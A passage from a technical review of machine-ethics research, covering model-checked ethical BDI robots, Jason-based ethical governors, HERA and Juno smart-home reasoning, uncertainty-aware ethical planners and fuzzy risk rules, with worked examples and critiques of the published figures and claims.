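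AJPF could not have confirmed all three printed formulas for a correct program, so Bremner and colleagues presumably checked different ones. They archived the verification files at the University of Liverpool in February 2019, so other researchers can check.

### Three options and the price of consistency

Adding a third option made the search far larger, because three options form three pairs and the first three comparisons alone have 27³ = 19,683 combinations. Bremner and colleagues stopped the check after a week.

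They finished it by restricting the environment to consistent comparisons. They assumed that every comparison is transitive, which means that if option 1 beats option 2 and option 2 beats option 3, then option 1 also beats option 3. They assumed the same of the overall ranking and ruled out two options each beating the other. The model still had 1,708,076 states, more than 1,400 times as many as with two options:

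| Property | Two options | Three options, consistent comparisons only |
|---|---|---|
| First Law | 43 s | 64 h 10 min |
| Second Law | 48 s | 72 h 33 min |
| Third Law | 52 s | 76 h 19 min |

A fourth property, that the agent eventually selects some option, also held only under the restriction. In the unrestricted environment, AJPF quickly found a case where the agent selects nothing because no option wins. This happens, for example, when option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3 and option 3 beats option 1. With consistent comparisons, AJPF confirmed the property in about three days.

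The agent selects an option only if it beats every other option, and each law follows from this by comparing options in pairs. For the laws, the assumption only makes the search small enough to finish. But the fourth property, which guarantees that the robot does something, cannot hold without the assumption.

The assumption is reasonable, because distances and times are numbers, and an ordering of numbers cannot be circular. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs in their supplementary material that the agent's comparisons are therefore consistent. But the proofs also assume that no two options have the same distance or time. If the two best options tied on every comparison, neither would beat the other, and the robot would select neither. Exact ties are unlikely with precise measurements, but they would be common on a grid like the one in the earlier verification, or in any program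 that rounds its figures. Bremner and colleagues leave this problem to further work.

Because of the assumption, part of the guarantee rests on an argument made by hand. AJPF skips every case with inconsistent comparisons, so the verification does not cover such a case if one arises in practice, for example because a program measures a distance twice and the person has moved in between. Judging by the failed check, the robot could then get no new task, possibly while someone was walking into danger.

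As a safeguard, Bremner and colleagues point to a method that turns the assumptions into a runtime monitor, which reports when the robot has left the conditions covered by the proof. Dennis and Fisher devote a chapter of *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023) to this kind of monitoring. They also return to the Asimov robot, in both the unrestricted and the restricted environment.

Three options may also be too few. Bremner and colleagues argue that three suffice because the planner generates three, but the agent adds these to the controller's own options, and in "save human" it chose among five. Five options form ten pairs, which gives about 200 trillion combinations for the first three comparisons before anyone removes the inconsistent ones. AJPF could not search them all. There is little reason to doubt the result, because the pair-by-pair argument for the laws works for any number of options,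 but that argument is about the rule and does not exhaustively check the program.

### Outside the proof

AJPF normally checks the program that the agent will run. For BDIPython, it checks a Java model that the translator builds from the Python code, and the translator accepts only simple rules. A guard can use "and", "or" and "not" to combine beliefs and comparisons, and a rule body must be a plain sequence of steps without loops or conditions. Bremner and colleagues admit that this approach combines the slowness of AJPF with the main drawback of checking a model instead of the program itself. They recommend building a model checker that works directly on Python.

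A more important gap is that the model excludes the Python code that decides which of two options leaves the human closer to danger. AJPF treats the code's result as an input and tries every possible value. If a programmer reversed the inequality sign in that code, as the printed definition does, the robot would prefer options that endanger people. All three laws would still pass the check, because the agent would correctly follow the wrong results. The thresholds are outside the proof for the same reason.

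Tests on the physical robots can catch such an error, because a robot with a reversed sign would let the proxy walk to A. This is a strong reason to do both experiments and proofs. But no experiment ran exactly the version that AJPF checked, which handles orders and uses the waiting and walking rules. According to Bremner and colleagues, these rules were switched off in the two experiments that included an order, and the one experiment that used them had no order. The versions differ by only a few lines, and with two options, checking the others would have been quick.

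### The claim to be first

The abstract calls the system the first such robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning. The conclusion describes it more broadly as "what is believed to be the first formally verified ethical robot", but a footnote limits that claim to a simple laboratory scenario.

In 2015, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* proved theorems about a new version of the consequence engine, not about the code on the e-pucks. Dennis and colleagues had also verified Ethan's choices, but Ethan controlled a simulated aircraft. The 2019 robot differs from both earlier systems because its model was generated automatically from rules written for a physical machine. Dennis describes the contribution modestly in slides from 2023, listing the work under the heading "Linking verified version to the actual robot".

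The abstract's version of the claim is therefore defensible, since it concerns only the reasoning. The phrase "formally verified ethical robot" goes too far, because the proof covers one of four modules and leaves out the simulation, the planner and the measurements on which every decision depends.

UWE Bristol's *Responsible robots*, a page about the impact of the university's research, goes further, calling the robot "the world’s first transparent and verifiable ethical robot" and omitting the footnote about the laboratory. It is also hard to call only this robot transparent, because Bremner and colleagues themselves credit the Andersons' GenEth with a principle that allows transparent explanations.

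The translator does not need to be rebuilt for each robot. According to Bremner and colleagues, a programmer only has to write the rules in BDIPython and list the inputs, and AJPF can then check the properties without further help. The MCAPL Project's software still includes the verification code for BDIPython. To handle anything other than a person walking towards a dangerous object, the robot would need new ethical rules and a new way for its planner to find interception points.

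## Reusable ethical governors built from BDI agents

The 2019 robot took all its evidence from one simulation of movement, which reveals little about a person's autonomy. Dennis and Fisher gave the example of a home robot whose owner smokes. The robot might have to ask whether the owner knows the risks and, if so, not interfere. Such cases need the scheme they had proposed in 2018, with several evidential reasoners and one declarative arbiter.

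*Ethical Governor Systems viewed as a Multi-Agent Problem* (Cardoso, Ene and colleagues, 2020) described the first implementation, which served a single application. Rafael Cardoso, Angelo Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher then described a general version in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022). They had presented it at an online workshop in May 2021, whose proceedings were published as *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Baldoni and Logan, 2022).

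Cardoso and colleagues were responding to what they call "ad-hoc extensions" of BDI systems. Ethan, for instance, changed Gwendolen's reasoning cycle, and the Casuist BDI-Agent added a memory of cases. The new governor consists of ordinary Jason agents and changes neither the language nor its reasoning cycle.

### One decision, message by message

The scheme has three kinds of agent. An *execution agent* asks for a decision and carries it out. Each *evidential reasoner* considers the situation in terms of one concern, such as safety, and suggests an option. An *arbiter* collects the suggestions and chooses among them.

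Suppose a robot accompanies a person through a radioactive site. It has followed closely for five steps and has just dropped back, and the person is now next to a cell with high radiation. With the rules and numbers from the first demonstration, the decision goes like this:

1. At start-up, every agent broadcasts its name, so the arbiter knows how many reasoners to expect.
2. The execution agent asks both reasoners for a suggestion.
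3. The safety reasoner finds the person in danger and the robot too far away to warn them. It sends the arbiter its type, its option ("move towards the human") and a utility of 3.
4. The autonomy reasoner finds that the robot's company has annoyed the person. It sends "stay put", also with a utility of 3.
5. The arbiter counts the replies. Once it has both, it multiplies each utility by a weight, 1.2 for safety and 1 for autonomy, and compares 3.6 with 3.
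6. It sends "move towards the human" to the execution agent, and the robot moves.

In general, the arbiter picks the suggestion with the highest *wᵢ* · *uᵢ*, where *uᵢ* is the utility reasoner *i* reports and *wᵢ* is that reasoner's weight. With equal weights, the two suggestions above would tie, and the arbiter would keep the one it examined first.

Cardoso and colleagues call this rule utilitarian, but a utilitarian would normally add up everything an option does for everyone. Here each reasoner reports only its favourite option, so the arbiter never learns what the safety reasoner would think of staying put. A compromise can therefore get lost. Imagine that the reasoners valued three options as follows:

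| Option | Safety | Autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk beside the person | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Call out from a distance | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stay away | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Calling out has the highest sum, with or without the extra weight for safety. But neither reasoner ranks it first, so neither suggests it, and the robot walks beside the person. The 2018 proposal would have avoided this, because in that design the robot submits its options and the reasoners assess them.

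### What the Jason code fixes

The code has two levels. The abstract level contains the plans for exchanging messages and counting replies, and two ready-made decision rules for the arbiter. It also stops other plans from running while the arbiter records a reply, so that two replies arriving together cannot cause a miscount.

A programmer imports this code and adds the rest:

- which of the system's actions need ethical reasoning at all
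- the rules by which each reasoner picks its option and rates it
- the arbiter's decision rule, with a weight or rank for each reasoner
- the plans that carry out the chosen action

For the inspection robot, the programmer wrote four lines of the arbiter: one import, the name of the decision rule and two weights. Nearly all the ethical content is in the reasoners.

The abstract level serves one execution agent at a time, and all the reasoners must report in the same form. Cardoso and colleagues left mixed forms to future work, such as combining a safety reasoner that reports utilities with an autonomy reasoner that applies rules. The arbiter also waits for every reasoner before it decides, and the protocol as described has no time limit. One crashed reasoner could therefore leave the robot without a verdict while someone walks into radiation.

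### The inspection robot

The first demonstration ran on a two-dimensional grid. A simulated human kept visiting a set of goal squares, and some of the other squares had low, medium or high radiation. The robot could approach the human, warn them, stay put or move away. Once warned, the human avoided the radiation where possible.

The safety reasoner suggested approaching or warning a human in danger, and gave these suggestions lower utilities when the radiation was weaker. The autonomy reasoner suggested keeping away from the human, most strongly when the human was annoyed. It counted the human as annoyed once the robot had spent four consecutive steps in a neighbouring square.

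Cardoso and colleagues varied the weights for autonomy and safety and ran the simulation for 200 steps with each setting. With more weight on autonomy, the human entered radiation considerably more often, especially the most dangerous squares when autonomy alone determined the robot's choice. With more weight on safety, the robot annoyed the human more often but did not reduce their exposure. The warnings already had high enough utilities to be chosen, so the extra weight only made the robot follow the human more closely.

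A developer could use such runs to choose the weights, as Cardoso and colleagues intended. The runs are less informative about autonomy, because the reasoner measures only how long the robot has stood too close. No rule covers the autonomy of a worker who understands the dose and decides to cross a contaminated square to save time.

### The smoking teenager

In the second demonstration, a smart home's air conditioning detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Each of four reasoners has one option and labels it "yes", "no" or "maybe" instead of giving it a number. A reasoner answers "maybe" when neither condition in the table holds.

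| Concern and rank | Option | Yes if | No if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (1) | Warn the parents | They are at home | They are out and the law allows minors to smoke |
| Law (2) | Warn the authorities | Smoking is illegal for minors, it has happened before and the parents are out | The law allows minors to smoke |
| Privacy (3) | Warn the teenager | It is the first time | It has happened before and the parents are at home |
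| Reliability (4) | Log the event | Logging is on and there is enough smoke | Logging is off |

The arbiter forwards every option marked "yes". If there are none, it forwards the "maybe" from the highest-ranked reasoner. If there are no "maybe" options either, the house does nothing. Cardoso and colleagues describe this as a simple form of deontic logic.

In the reported run, the house had no beliefs about the law, the parents or earlier incidents. Missing beliefs count as false, so the house acted as if smoking were legal for minors, the parents were out and this was the first time. Only the privacy reasoner returned "yes", and the house warned the teenager.

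That run contains no real conflict, since only one option had a clear recommendation. Suppose instead that the parents are at home the first time it happens. The safety and privacy reasoners now both return "yes", the arbiter forwards both options, and the house selects the first in the list. The ranking of safety above privacy has no effect, because the arbiter uses it only when no reasoner returns "yes". The privacy reasoner also can't recommend against warning the parents, the option most likely to invade the teenager's privacy, because it can evaluate only its own option.

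Both demonstrations were simulations, and Cardoso and colleagues did not run the governor on a robot or formally verify it. Yet verification was one reason for the split, because Dennis and Fisher had argued that engineers could verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

### An ethical agent beside a driving agent

In 2021, Dennis and Fisher worked with Gleifer Vaz Alves on a design for autonomous cars. They had already programmed a BDI agent with the British rules for road junctions and model-checked it. *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions on a Road Traffic Scenario* adds an ethical agent, which monitors the traffic and the driving agent and sends recommendations to the driving agent or to the human driver.

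Its values draw on the German ethics code for automated driving, a set of 20 guidelines that puts the protection of people first. The ethical agent assigns each plan one utility:

- 10 if other road users are safe
- 10 if the passengers are safe
- 9 if the car obeys the traffic rules
- −1 for minor damage to the car
- −2 for minor damage to something in the street, such as a sign

The governor recommends the plan with the highest utility. If the two best plans tie, it may try another plan or tell the human to take over. The handover reflects the ethics code's principle that nobody can program a choice between lives in a way that is beyond ethical question.

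Alves and colleagues give two examples in which the car has a green light and a pedestrian is hurrying across. In the first, no other car is around, and the agent recommends braking because keeping the pedestrian safe scores 10 and obeying the traffic rules scores 9. They treat braking at a green light as breaking a rule, which is debatable, since a green light normally permits a driver to go but doesn't require it. In the second, a car is close behind. One plan keeps the pedestrian safe and the other protects the passengers, so both score 10 and the agent hands control to the human.

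The car hands over control when the pedestrian is already in the road, and a driver who has not been steering needs time to understand the situation. As Alves and colleagues summarise it, the code requires the car to enter a safe condition autonomously in an emergency. The tie also results partly from the scoring. Each plan's utility reflects a single consideration, so a plan that protected both the pedestrian and the passengers would score the same 10 as a plan that protected only one of these groups.

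Unlike Arkin's governor, the ethical agent cannot block actions. The driving agent may accept a recommendation, ask for another one or dismiss it. It can therefore correct a bad recommendation, but verifying the ethical agent alone would not show that the car behaves ethically. Alves and colleagues had not yet implemented the design. They planned to write it in Gwendolen and use AJPF to check, for instance, whether following a given recommendation always leaves the road user safe.

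### Governor modules and ethics in every decision

Alves and colleagues call their design a governor module because one component does all the ethical reasoning and constrains the rest of the system. Dennis contrasts such systems with global ethical systems, which treat every decision as an ethical one.

*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) brings together defenders of both designs. Two of them, Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, want an "ethical substrate" inside the operating system, with which all of the agent's code must comply. They describe the alternative as putting safeguards above the operating system and restricting only the obviously dangerous capabilities. They grant that this is quicker to build but argue that it leaves room for unforeseen unethical behaviour. They say that only the substrate guarantees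 that the chosen ethical code stays in force when criminals attack the system.

The first objection applies to the Jason governor, whose programmer decides in advance which actions need ethical reasoning. Any other action bypasses all the reasoners. A smart home might send every smoke alarm to the arbiter but share its heating records, which show when each person is at home, without consulting the privacy reasoner.

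The claim about attackers is harder to accept as a guarantee. An ordinary program would have difficulty bypassing a substrate, but the substrate offers no protection against someone who can alter the operating system or feed the substrate false information. It also needs correct descriptions of what each action does, as the smart home that refused to evacuate shows.

In the same paper, Dennis treats the choice between the two designs as partly an engineering question. Some settings require rigorous ethical reasoning behind every decision, while others need only a governor with transparent rules on top of a system that may include learned components. She expects the need for pervasive ethical reasoning to grow as systems become more sophisticated and enter settings that their designers understand less well. A governor is more practical for a robot with a few dangerous actions that its designers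 can list, but less suitable for a household assistant, because almost anything the assistant does can affect someone's privacy.

### Where the conflict goes

Even with the concerns split, someone still has to decide how much annoyance a person should put up with for a given reduction in radiation. In the inspection demonstration, the arbiter's weight of 1.2 for safety is supposed to represent that decision.

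Moving the conflict to one place would still be useful, because a reader could find the trade-off in a few lines and a developer could change it without touching the reasoners. But the demonstrations only partly achieve this. Raising the weight for safety produced no more warnings because the safety reasoner's own utilities had already determined the outcome. Whoever chose those utilities had weighed safety against autonomy, perhaps without meaning to. Two teams writing reasoners independently would also need a common scale, or the reasoner with the larger numbers would prevail. In the smart home, the trade-offs are in the conditions for "yes" and "no", and the arbiter's ranking settles only the cases in which no reasoner gives a definite answer.

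The same difficulty arises earlier in a global system, when its designers choose an ethical theory. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu report that the main theories they have formalised contradict one another in pairs, and that they have no finished solution. In the same paper, Vivek Nallur proposes that the machine follow the principle that the people immediately affected prefer. His example is a telepresence robot in elder care, whose camera lets a caregiver check on a patient who expects privacy in the bedroom. Recorded preferences would help if the patient and the caregiver agreed on when the camera may be on, but if they disagreed, the designers would again have to decide whose preference counts for more.

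Dennis has also questioned whether philosophical theories are the right starting point, since ordinary people rarely use them and still act morally. In 2021 she hoped to explore responsibilities as an alternative, and the group later published *Towards Forward Responsibility in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023).

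## Ethical agents for changing contexts and uncertain outcomes

Although Dennis doubts that philosophical theories are the right starting point, she helped build an agent that can use several of them. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents Juno, a BDI agent that passes moral questions to an ethical reasoner called HERA. Juno can change the values it reasons with when its circumstances change. For example, people need to see in the evening but not while they are asleep. A fixed list of severities cannot express this difference. Ethan had a separate ranking for each phase of flight, but there was no account of how it would obtain these rankings.

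### How HERA judges a fire at night

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library, not a BDI agent. It takes a description of a situation and determines which actions an ethical theory permits. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) included several theories in it for practical reasons. An action that more than one theory permits may be acceptable to more people, and a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its theories conflict.

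A HERA model lists actions, background facts and consequences, each either true or false. Every consequence has a mechanism, a formula that determines when it occurs. The model also gives utilities to consequences and, for some theories, records which consequences each action intends. Dennis and Fisher published a simplified model of the smart home that would not evacuate. Its main mechanisms are:

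```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
```

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety has a utility of 10. If the other consequences count as 0, a fire at night gives these totals:

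| Option | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People stay in danger | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | People can see but stay in danger | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation in the dark | Nobody can see the way out | 0 |
| Do both | People leave and are safe | 9 |

A utilitarian reasoner permits only the option with the highest total, so the house turns on the lights and evacuates.

The principle of double effect has five conditions in this system:

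1. The action itself is not bad.
2. No intended consequence is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

HERA tests whether one consequence is the means to another by removing the first and recalculating. Suppose the house does both actions, but HERA sets `lights_on` to false, overriding the mechanism that normally determines it. People can no longer see, so they do not leave and are not safe. The lights therefore cause people's safety, and because the lights have a negative utility, the principle forbids the evacuation. It also forbids the remaining options because none has a total utility above zero.

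Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to the ban on bad means. The model as printed also breaks both conditions on intentions, because it lists "lights on" as an intended consequence despite its negative utility, and the only other intended consequence, people leaving the house, has no positive utility. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on. This would remove the bad means and the bad intention, but the designers would still have to list people's safety as an intended consequence.

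The repair changes the verdict only because the designer has divided one event into two. The lamp still uses the same electricity. This makes double effect harder to use safely than a utilitarian sum, which is 9 under either description.

### Updating the model when the context changes

Dennis and colleagues define a context by a guard, like the one on a BDI plan, and an update to the ethical model. An update can change utilities, change how a consequence affects someone, add goals and add facts. In their example, safety is worth 50, seeing is worth 10 and using electricity costs 1. If nobody is in danger, safety adds the same 50 to every option and can be left out:

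| Context | Update | Lights on | Lights off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark evening | None (default model) | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 |
| Day | People can see without lights | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| Night, residents asleep | Seeing is worth 0 | −1 | 0 |

The utilitarian agent therefore turns on the lights only in the evening.

In each reasoning cycle, Juno perceives its surroundings and infers further beliefs. It then restores the default model, applies every update whose guard is true and sends the resulting model to HERA. HERA returns the permissible actions, and Juno executes one of them, or does nothing if there are none. Juno restores the default each time because updates can add facts and goals but cannot delete them. Otherwise, the fact that people can see would stay in the model after sunset.

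Several contexts can apply at once, such as night and fire. Dennis and colleagues require that any two contexts that can occur together agree on every value they both set. Suppose one update sets the cost of leaving the house to 0 during a fire and another sets it to 5 during a frost. A fire can break out during a frost, so the designers must settle the conflict before they run the agent. With this rule, the order of the updates doesn't matter, but the rule excludes conflicts between contexts instead of resolving them.

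Nallur objected in 2020 that people have to build HERA's causal models by hand and that an agent cannot revise them in a new environment. Juno addresses only part of this objection, because its updates change values and facts but not mechanisms. It cannot learn, for instance, that smoke stops people from seeing even when the lights are on.

### The games console and the proof about fire

The main case study develops a smart home that Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues presented in a 2018 poster, *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*. The house can turn on the lights, switch on a games console or start an evacuation. The console keeps noisy children quiet, which helps a parent who wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents.

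Dennis and colleagues ran Juno with a utilitarian reasoner and with one based on Immanuel Kant's rule against using people merely as means. HERA's version of this rule appeared in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018). A person is a means if the plan reaches its goal through something that affects them, and an end if the goal benefits them. The rule permits an action only if everyone the action uses as a means is also an end.

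The utilitarian agent switches on the console in both cases. The Kantian agent does so only for the presents, because the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent's television programme. It refuses to switch on the console for the programme even when the children enjoy playing, because their enjoyment is not the goal.

The Kantian rule can only forbid actions, so on a quiet evening it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, without ranking them. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions that the Kantian reasoner permitted.

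They used AJPF to check one safety property:

□ (B fire → ◇ D evacuate)

Here D means that the agent has attempted the action. In words, whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. AJPF searched every combination and sequence of contexts, and the property held for both agents. The property sets no deadline and does not require that anyone gets out. For the Kantian agent, the result also depends on the utilitarian reasoner, because the Kantian rule gives no preference for evacuating.

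The check is most useful when residents change the values. A family might adjust the rules on screen time, and AJPF could then confirm that the house still evacuates its residents or produce a sequence of events in which it doesn't. A fire at night would be one such sequence under the double-effect model above.

### Looking back from every possible outcome

HERA's mechanisms give each action a single, certain result. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended similar principles from single actions to whole plans, but still did not include probabilities. The usual way to include chance is to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results, but this requires measuring everything of moral importance on one scale.

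*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The agent considers each way a choice could turn out and checks whether it could still defend the choice if that outcome occurred. For example, someone might choose between taking an apple and tossing a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, they can defend the choice because they had a good chance of something far better. If they take the apple, they have no comparable defence for giving up that chance, so the procedure recommends the coin toss.

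The program turns every possible outcome into an argument for the action that led to it. An outcome of one action attacks an outcome of another if a moral theory answers yes to two questions:

- Did the attacked outcome turn out worse?
- Was the action behind it also expected to be worse?

A bad result does not justify an objection if the decision was reasonable when it was made. For each action, the program adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that nothing attacks, then chooses the action with the highest total.

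In the test case, a university library's software knows that every other student in a course has borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book to a student who starts revising the night before a test. There is a 60% chance that the student uses the recommendation, which raises the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. There is also a 5% chance that the others discover how the library used their data. The expected utilities are:

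| Values | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Discovery also costs 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Discovery costs 5 instead | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |

Ordinary expected utility gives the same three answers, so these cases mainly demonstrate a new form of explanation. In a further test, Kolker and colleagues added a rule against misusing data. Recommending the book always breaks this rule, so every outcome of that action is open to objection. Ignoring the book is open to objection only if the student fails, which leaves a 30% chance of an acceptable outcome, so the program ignores the book.

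This program is not a BDI agent, but Kolker and colleagues suggest it could become a module on top of an existing agent, like the governors that Cardoso's group built in Jason.

### Planning with several moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), by the same group, extends the method from single choices to sequences of actions. Its program is an offline planner, which works out a whole plan before anyone acts, and is not a BDI agent either.

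The planner represents the world as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under chance. The model has a set of states, a set of actions and a probability for each state that an action can lead to. A plan, or policy, specifies an action for every state and time step. The planner adds moral theories, each with its own measure of better and worse outcomes, and a ranking of the theories that allows ties.

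The example comes from an older debate in ethics. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour. He could take insulin from his neighbour Carla without permission. In that case both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15 and both die with probability 0.1. If each death counts −10, the expected utilities are:

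stealing now: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

waiting: (1 − 0.4²) × (−10) = −8.4

To keep the comparison small, leave out the plan of waiting one hour and then stealing. Suppose the planner uses utilitarianism and an absolute rule against stealing. It scores each plan by its non-acceptability:

non-acceptability = sum over all outcomes of (probability × number of theories that object)

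Waiting is open to a utilitarian objection if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. Stealing is not open to one, even if both die, because it had the better prospects. Under the rule, stealing is open to objection in every outcome. When one theory ranks above the other, the lower theory's objections do not count against the plan that is better under the higher theory.

| Ranking | Stealing | Waiting | Choice |
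|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.84 | Wait |
| Utilitarianism first | 0 | 0.84 | Steal |
| Rule first | 1 | 0 | Wait |

(This follows the verbal definition. The printed formula counts every attacking outcome separately, which raises the score for stealing but does not change the choices here.)

With equal ranks, the result depends on how the designers divide up their moral concerns. If they add a third theory that counts only Hal's welfare, waiting rises to 1.68 and the planner chooses stealing, even though utilitarianism had already counted Hal's death. The designers therefore have to justify the list of theories as well as the ranking.

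The tests used a more detailed version of the story. Hal's delivery is 200 minutes away, each step lasts ten minutes, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each step without insulin. He may be caught on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave a smaller or larger sum of money for what he takes. The larger sum has a 70% chance of covering Carla's loss.

| Theories | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
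|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| The same, Carla first | Wait | 0 |
| The same, Hal first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, with a rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, with a rule that allows stealing if Hal compensates Carla | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

The paper attributes the 0.109 to outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but judging from the figures, it seems to come from Carla. Her expected utility is −1.10, which corresponds to about an 11% chance of death if a death still counts as −10. Hal's theory also gives no grounds for objecting to the plan with the best prospects for Hal.

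The rule against stealing adds only 0.128, although it added 1 in the smaller example. The difference is presumably that Hal now rarely lives long enough to take the insulin, and the rule objects only to outcomes in which he does. A planned theft that will probably fail is therefore hardly objectionable, which few defenders of an absolute rule would accept. The last result fits the same reading, because 30% of 0.128 added to 0.109 gives 0.147. (The published table ranks Carla's welfare lower in that test, but the figure matches equal ranks.)

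The planner can also pursue ordinary goals within a budget. Without a limit, an investment program might give to charity until its owner went bankrupt. In two tests with a budget, the planner chose the best plan for Carla that stayed within it.

Each test took less than a tenth of a second, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, and the planner compares them all. The paper therefore recommends the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. It reports no formal verification of the program.

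### Fuzzy rules for ethical risk

Abeer Dyoub and Francesca Lisi deal with vagueness rather than chance in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025). In fuzzy logic, "the illness is severe" can be true to degree 0.9. This number measures how well "severe" describes the patient's condition, not the probability that the illness is severe. Their system consists of if-then rules and is not a BDI agent.

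Their case study is the Andersons' patient who refuses medicine. A care robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10, then converts the ratings into degrees of truth for words such as "low" or "bad". Nine combinations determine the risk of physical harm:

| Severity | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
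| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The robot accepts a patient's refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium and tries again at once if it is high. Autonomy is not an input, so the robot would immediately press a competent patient with a severe illness and an average mental condition.

Each rule also has a certainty factor, which represents the experts' confidence in it. The conclusion's degree of truth is the lowest degree among the rule's conditions, multiplied by this factor. If severity is high to degree 0.9 and the mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, the rule for high risk has a factor of 0.9 and gives

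min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72

Dyoub and Lisi translate the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which places stand for statements and transitions stand for rules. They then trace which statements can become true from a given starting point, which reveals any missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning or redundant rules. They found none of these errors in the case study. The checks cover only the structure of the rules.

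Dyoub and Lisi checked the content of the rules against a reference model that they discussed with experts in the field. They found that the robot ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. They added this factor, so the robot now tries again later if the immediate risk is low but the long-term consequences are not.

Dyoub and Lisi then ran two numerical tests. The calculation above passed one, in which the experts required high risk to be true to a degree above 0.7. The other required "try again later" to exceed 0.7 for a patient with low immediate risk and medium long-term consequences. Dyoub and Lisi calculated 0.64 and concluded that the model still contained errors.

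Their calculation leaves out the certainty factor of the final rule. Including it reduces the result to 0.51. The test could not have succeeded with any patient, because both rules in the chain have a factor of 0.8, so even perfectly true inputs give at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The experts' required value and the certainty factors contradict each other, so one of them has to change.

When they reported this work, Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the risk module, in Python. They were still working on the rest of the system and looking for tools to automate the checks.

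### Moral reasons in a learning agent

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds explicit moral reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The paper argues that teaching ethics through rewards tends to favour consequentialism, because designers assign the rewards to outcomes. It instead proposes a separate ethics module, where a reasoning unit infers the agent's moral obligations and other components are meant to guarantee that the agent complies with them.

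The module resembles a governor placed beside a learned controller, but this is again not a BDI agent. The guarantee covers only the obligations that the reasoning unit infers.

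## The same decision under each system's rule

The systems in this field were built for tasks as different as air strikes and smart homes, so their published results are hard to compare. A single decision makes the differences between their rules easier to see. Take Winfield's hole example, in which a person is walking towards a hole and the robot can stop them only by driving into their path, but suppose that the collision now destroys the robot. Higher scores mean more harm:

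| Option | Robot | Human | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Only "ahead right" keeps the person out of the hole. Most people would want the robot to choose it, since a wrecked machine is a smaller loss than a human life.

### Vetoes, sums and priorities

A veto on all harm to people forbids every option, because the human's score is above 0 in each row. The robot then responds to the refusal as its designers specified, usually by stopping, and the person falls. Limiting the veto to injuries that the robot itself causes is worse, because the rule then forbids only the rescue and permits all three options that let the person fall, even the one that also wrecks the robot.

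An equal-weight sum also lets the person fall, because 10 is lower than 14. If the designers multiply the human's score by a weight *w*, the robot attempts the rescue when

10 + 4*w* < 10*w*, so *w* > 10/6 ≈ 1.67

A weight of 2 is therefore enough here. But if the collision reduced the human's score only from 10 to 9, the weight would have to be more than 10. A designer who tested only the first case could end up with a robot that puts people first in some emergencies but not in others.

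Putting the human first avoids this problem. Winfield's original if-then rule and the later declarative filter both choose "ahead right" because it has the lowest human score, 4. Neither uses the robot's own score to make this choice.

The Ethical Layer and the BDI robot of 2019 use distances instead of these scores. Suppose the robot ends up in the hole and the person stops half a metre away. The person's safety score in Vanderelst and Winfield's 2017 formula is then 0.92. Once that score passes the threshold of 0.75, the formula counts only the robot's obedience and its own safety, which is 0.08. If nobody has given an order, the rescue therefore scores 0.08, the same as an option in which the person falls. Read literally, the formula does not favour intervening. The 2019 robot does choose the rescue, at its first comparison, because the rescue leaves the person further from the danger.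 Neither system counts the collision itself as harm to the person, so both would rate a gentle block and one that broke the person's leg as equally good.

### What Ethan and double effect need

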